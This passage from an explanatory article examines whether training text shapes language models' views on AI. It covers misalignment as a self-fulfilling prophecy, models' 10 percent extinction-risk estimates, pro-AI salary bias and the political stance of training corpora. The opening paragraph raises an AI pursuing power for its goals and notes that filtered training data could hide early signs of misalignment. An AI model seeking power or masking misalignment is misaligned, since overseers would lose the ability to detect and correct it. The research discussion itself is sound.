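A more basic criticism is that an AI with almost any goal can achieve more of it with more power, so the main danger would exist even if nobody had written about it. If so, cleaning the training data would hide the early signs of misalignment and leave the cause in place. The experiment can't settle this, because its models were far too weak to plan a bid for power.

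AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* disputes the size of the effect. The group argues that text about misalignment makes a model misaligned only if it is very prominent in training and little later training counteracts it. It calls any one scenario "a drop in the ocean". The group has a stake in the answer because it wrote *AI 2027*, a disaster scenario that was among the sources for the article questions.

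The results partly support this. The versions that stayed worse than the ordinary model after further training had received a concentrated dose near the end of the earlier training, rather than a few essays scattered through a corpus. But the further training didn't erase the effect of that dose, and the benefit of good examples lasted too. The argument about a single scenario also doesn't cover the combined effect of thousands of similar texts. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher whose 2025 essay drew attention to the problem, said it was still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

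### Models' own answers about AI

If training text shapes a model's opinions, it might be possible to infer something about the text from those opinions. In November 2026, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 models a question from a survey of AI researchers. The question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. The models' median answer was 10 percent, and nine in ten models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The researchers' median was 5 percent, but their answers varied about five times as much as the models' did. When the models had to choose among four possible causes, they chose loss of control over AI 88 percent of the time.

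A corpus can produce such answers without being mostly pessimistic. News reports that repeat the results of a few expert surveys could teach a model to answer "10 percent" even if skeptical articles outnumbered pessimistic ones ten to one. Of the models' explanations, 18 percent mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk also thinks the answers reflect published estimates and choices developers made in later training. Newer models agreed more closely with one another but didn't give higher probabilities. This is some evidence that alarming posts since 2023 haven't made each generation of models more pessimistic, although later training could have hidden such a trend.

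Models look enthusiastic about AI when asked other questions. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for their top five investments, fields of study, careers and start-up ideas. AI appeared in 75 percent of the lists, usually in first place. The researchers asked for the "top" or "most promising" options at the moment, and this wording makes models recommend AI more often.

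The salary test is more persuasive because it has correct answers. The models overestimated pay by 11.0 percent for AI jobs and by 3.5 percent for otherwise similar jobs. Changing only the job title to an AI one raised the estimate by about 10 percent, although AI jobs in the matched records paid only 2.7 percent more. The models also overestimated the number of degrees that AI programs award, by 28 percent more than for other computing programs.

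Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that public excitement about AI entered the training data. They also mention another possible cause, later training that rewards answers that sound helpful and ambitious. They didn't test either explanation. Overestimating an AI engineer's salary isn't an accelerationist position, and job advertisements and business news could produce that error without any accelerationist writing in the training data.

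The two studies are compatible. Someone can think that AI is a good career and that it has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, as plenty of people at AI companies do. But someone guessing the balance of the training text would expect a lot of pessimism based on the first study and a lot of promotion based on the second.

### From answers back to training text

The best evidence that the inference can work comes from politics. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the corpora behind three families of open models and labeled their stances on eight issues, including migration and the environment. They scored each corpus on each issue from the number of documents for a policy (*S*) and against it (*O*):

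*Stance* = (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

They then asked the models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting guides. Across the eight issues, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with those of their training data, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

A high correlation isn't enough to work out a model's score from its corpus's score. Suppose a corpus scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three issues and the model scored 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The correlation would be perfect, but the model would be three times as one-sided as its data. The score also leaves out neutral documents, so adding a million of them to a corpus with 60 documents in favor and 40 against wouldn't change it. Because all the corpora leaned the same way on every issue, the study can't show how a corpus with the opposite leaning would affect a model. Ceron and colleagues also warn that the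 association they found doesn't establish causation.

Later training adds more uncertainty. In Olmo 3's pretraining data, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1, but in the example conversations used afterward the ratio was 6.3 to 1. Olmo 3 already leaned in the same directions before it was trained on those conversations, though less consistently. By contrast, *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) found that later training moved answers about countries toward the developer's own country or region in six of seven model families, and that the base models were often much more neutral.

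Later training can change a model's opinion of a subject even if the training data never mentions it. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) tracked brand recommendations through three open training pipelines. Training on pairs of better and worse answers changed the recommended brand by 11 to 24 percentage points, although the pairs contained almost no brands. It also changed the models' choice of sauce from ketchup to pesto. A developer could therefore unintentionally make a chatbot express more or less worry about AI without including any text about AI.

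*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) suggests that both pretraining and later training affect a model's biases. A "deep" component of bias stayed close to its pretraining level, while a "shallow" component grew with each later stage. The total share of bias rose from 36 percent after training on example conversations to 52 percent at the end of training.

A finished chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how much pessimistic, skeptical or accelerationist text its developer used, particularly on subjects where the developer has a commercial interest. Base models should be a better guide, but they answer survey questions less consistently, and both Kauk and Trabelsi and colleagues tested models already trained to follow instructions.

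Researchers could properly check how this balance affects a model by using Olmo 3, because its developers have released the training data and the model at several stages. They could ask each version about AI policy and compare the answers with the stances in the corpus. Ceron and colleagues have already drawn a random sample of 473,837 documents from that corpus. If 0.3 percent of those were pessimistic, the sample would contain about 1,400 pessimistic documents for researchers to label.
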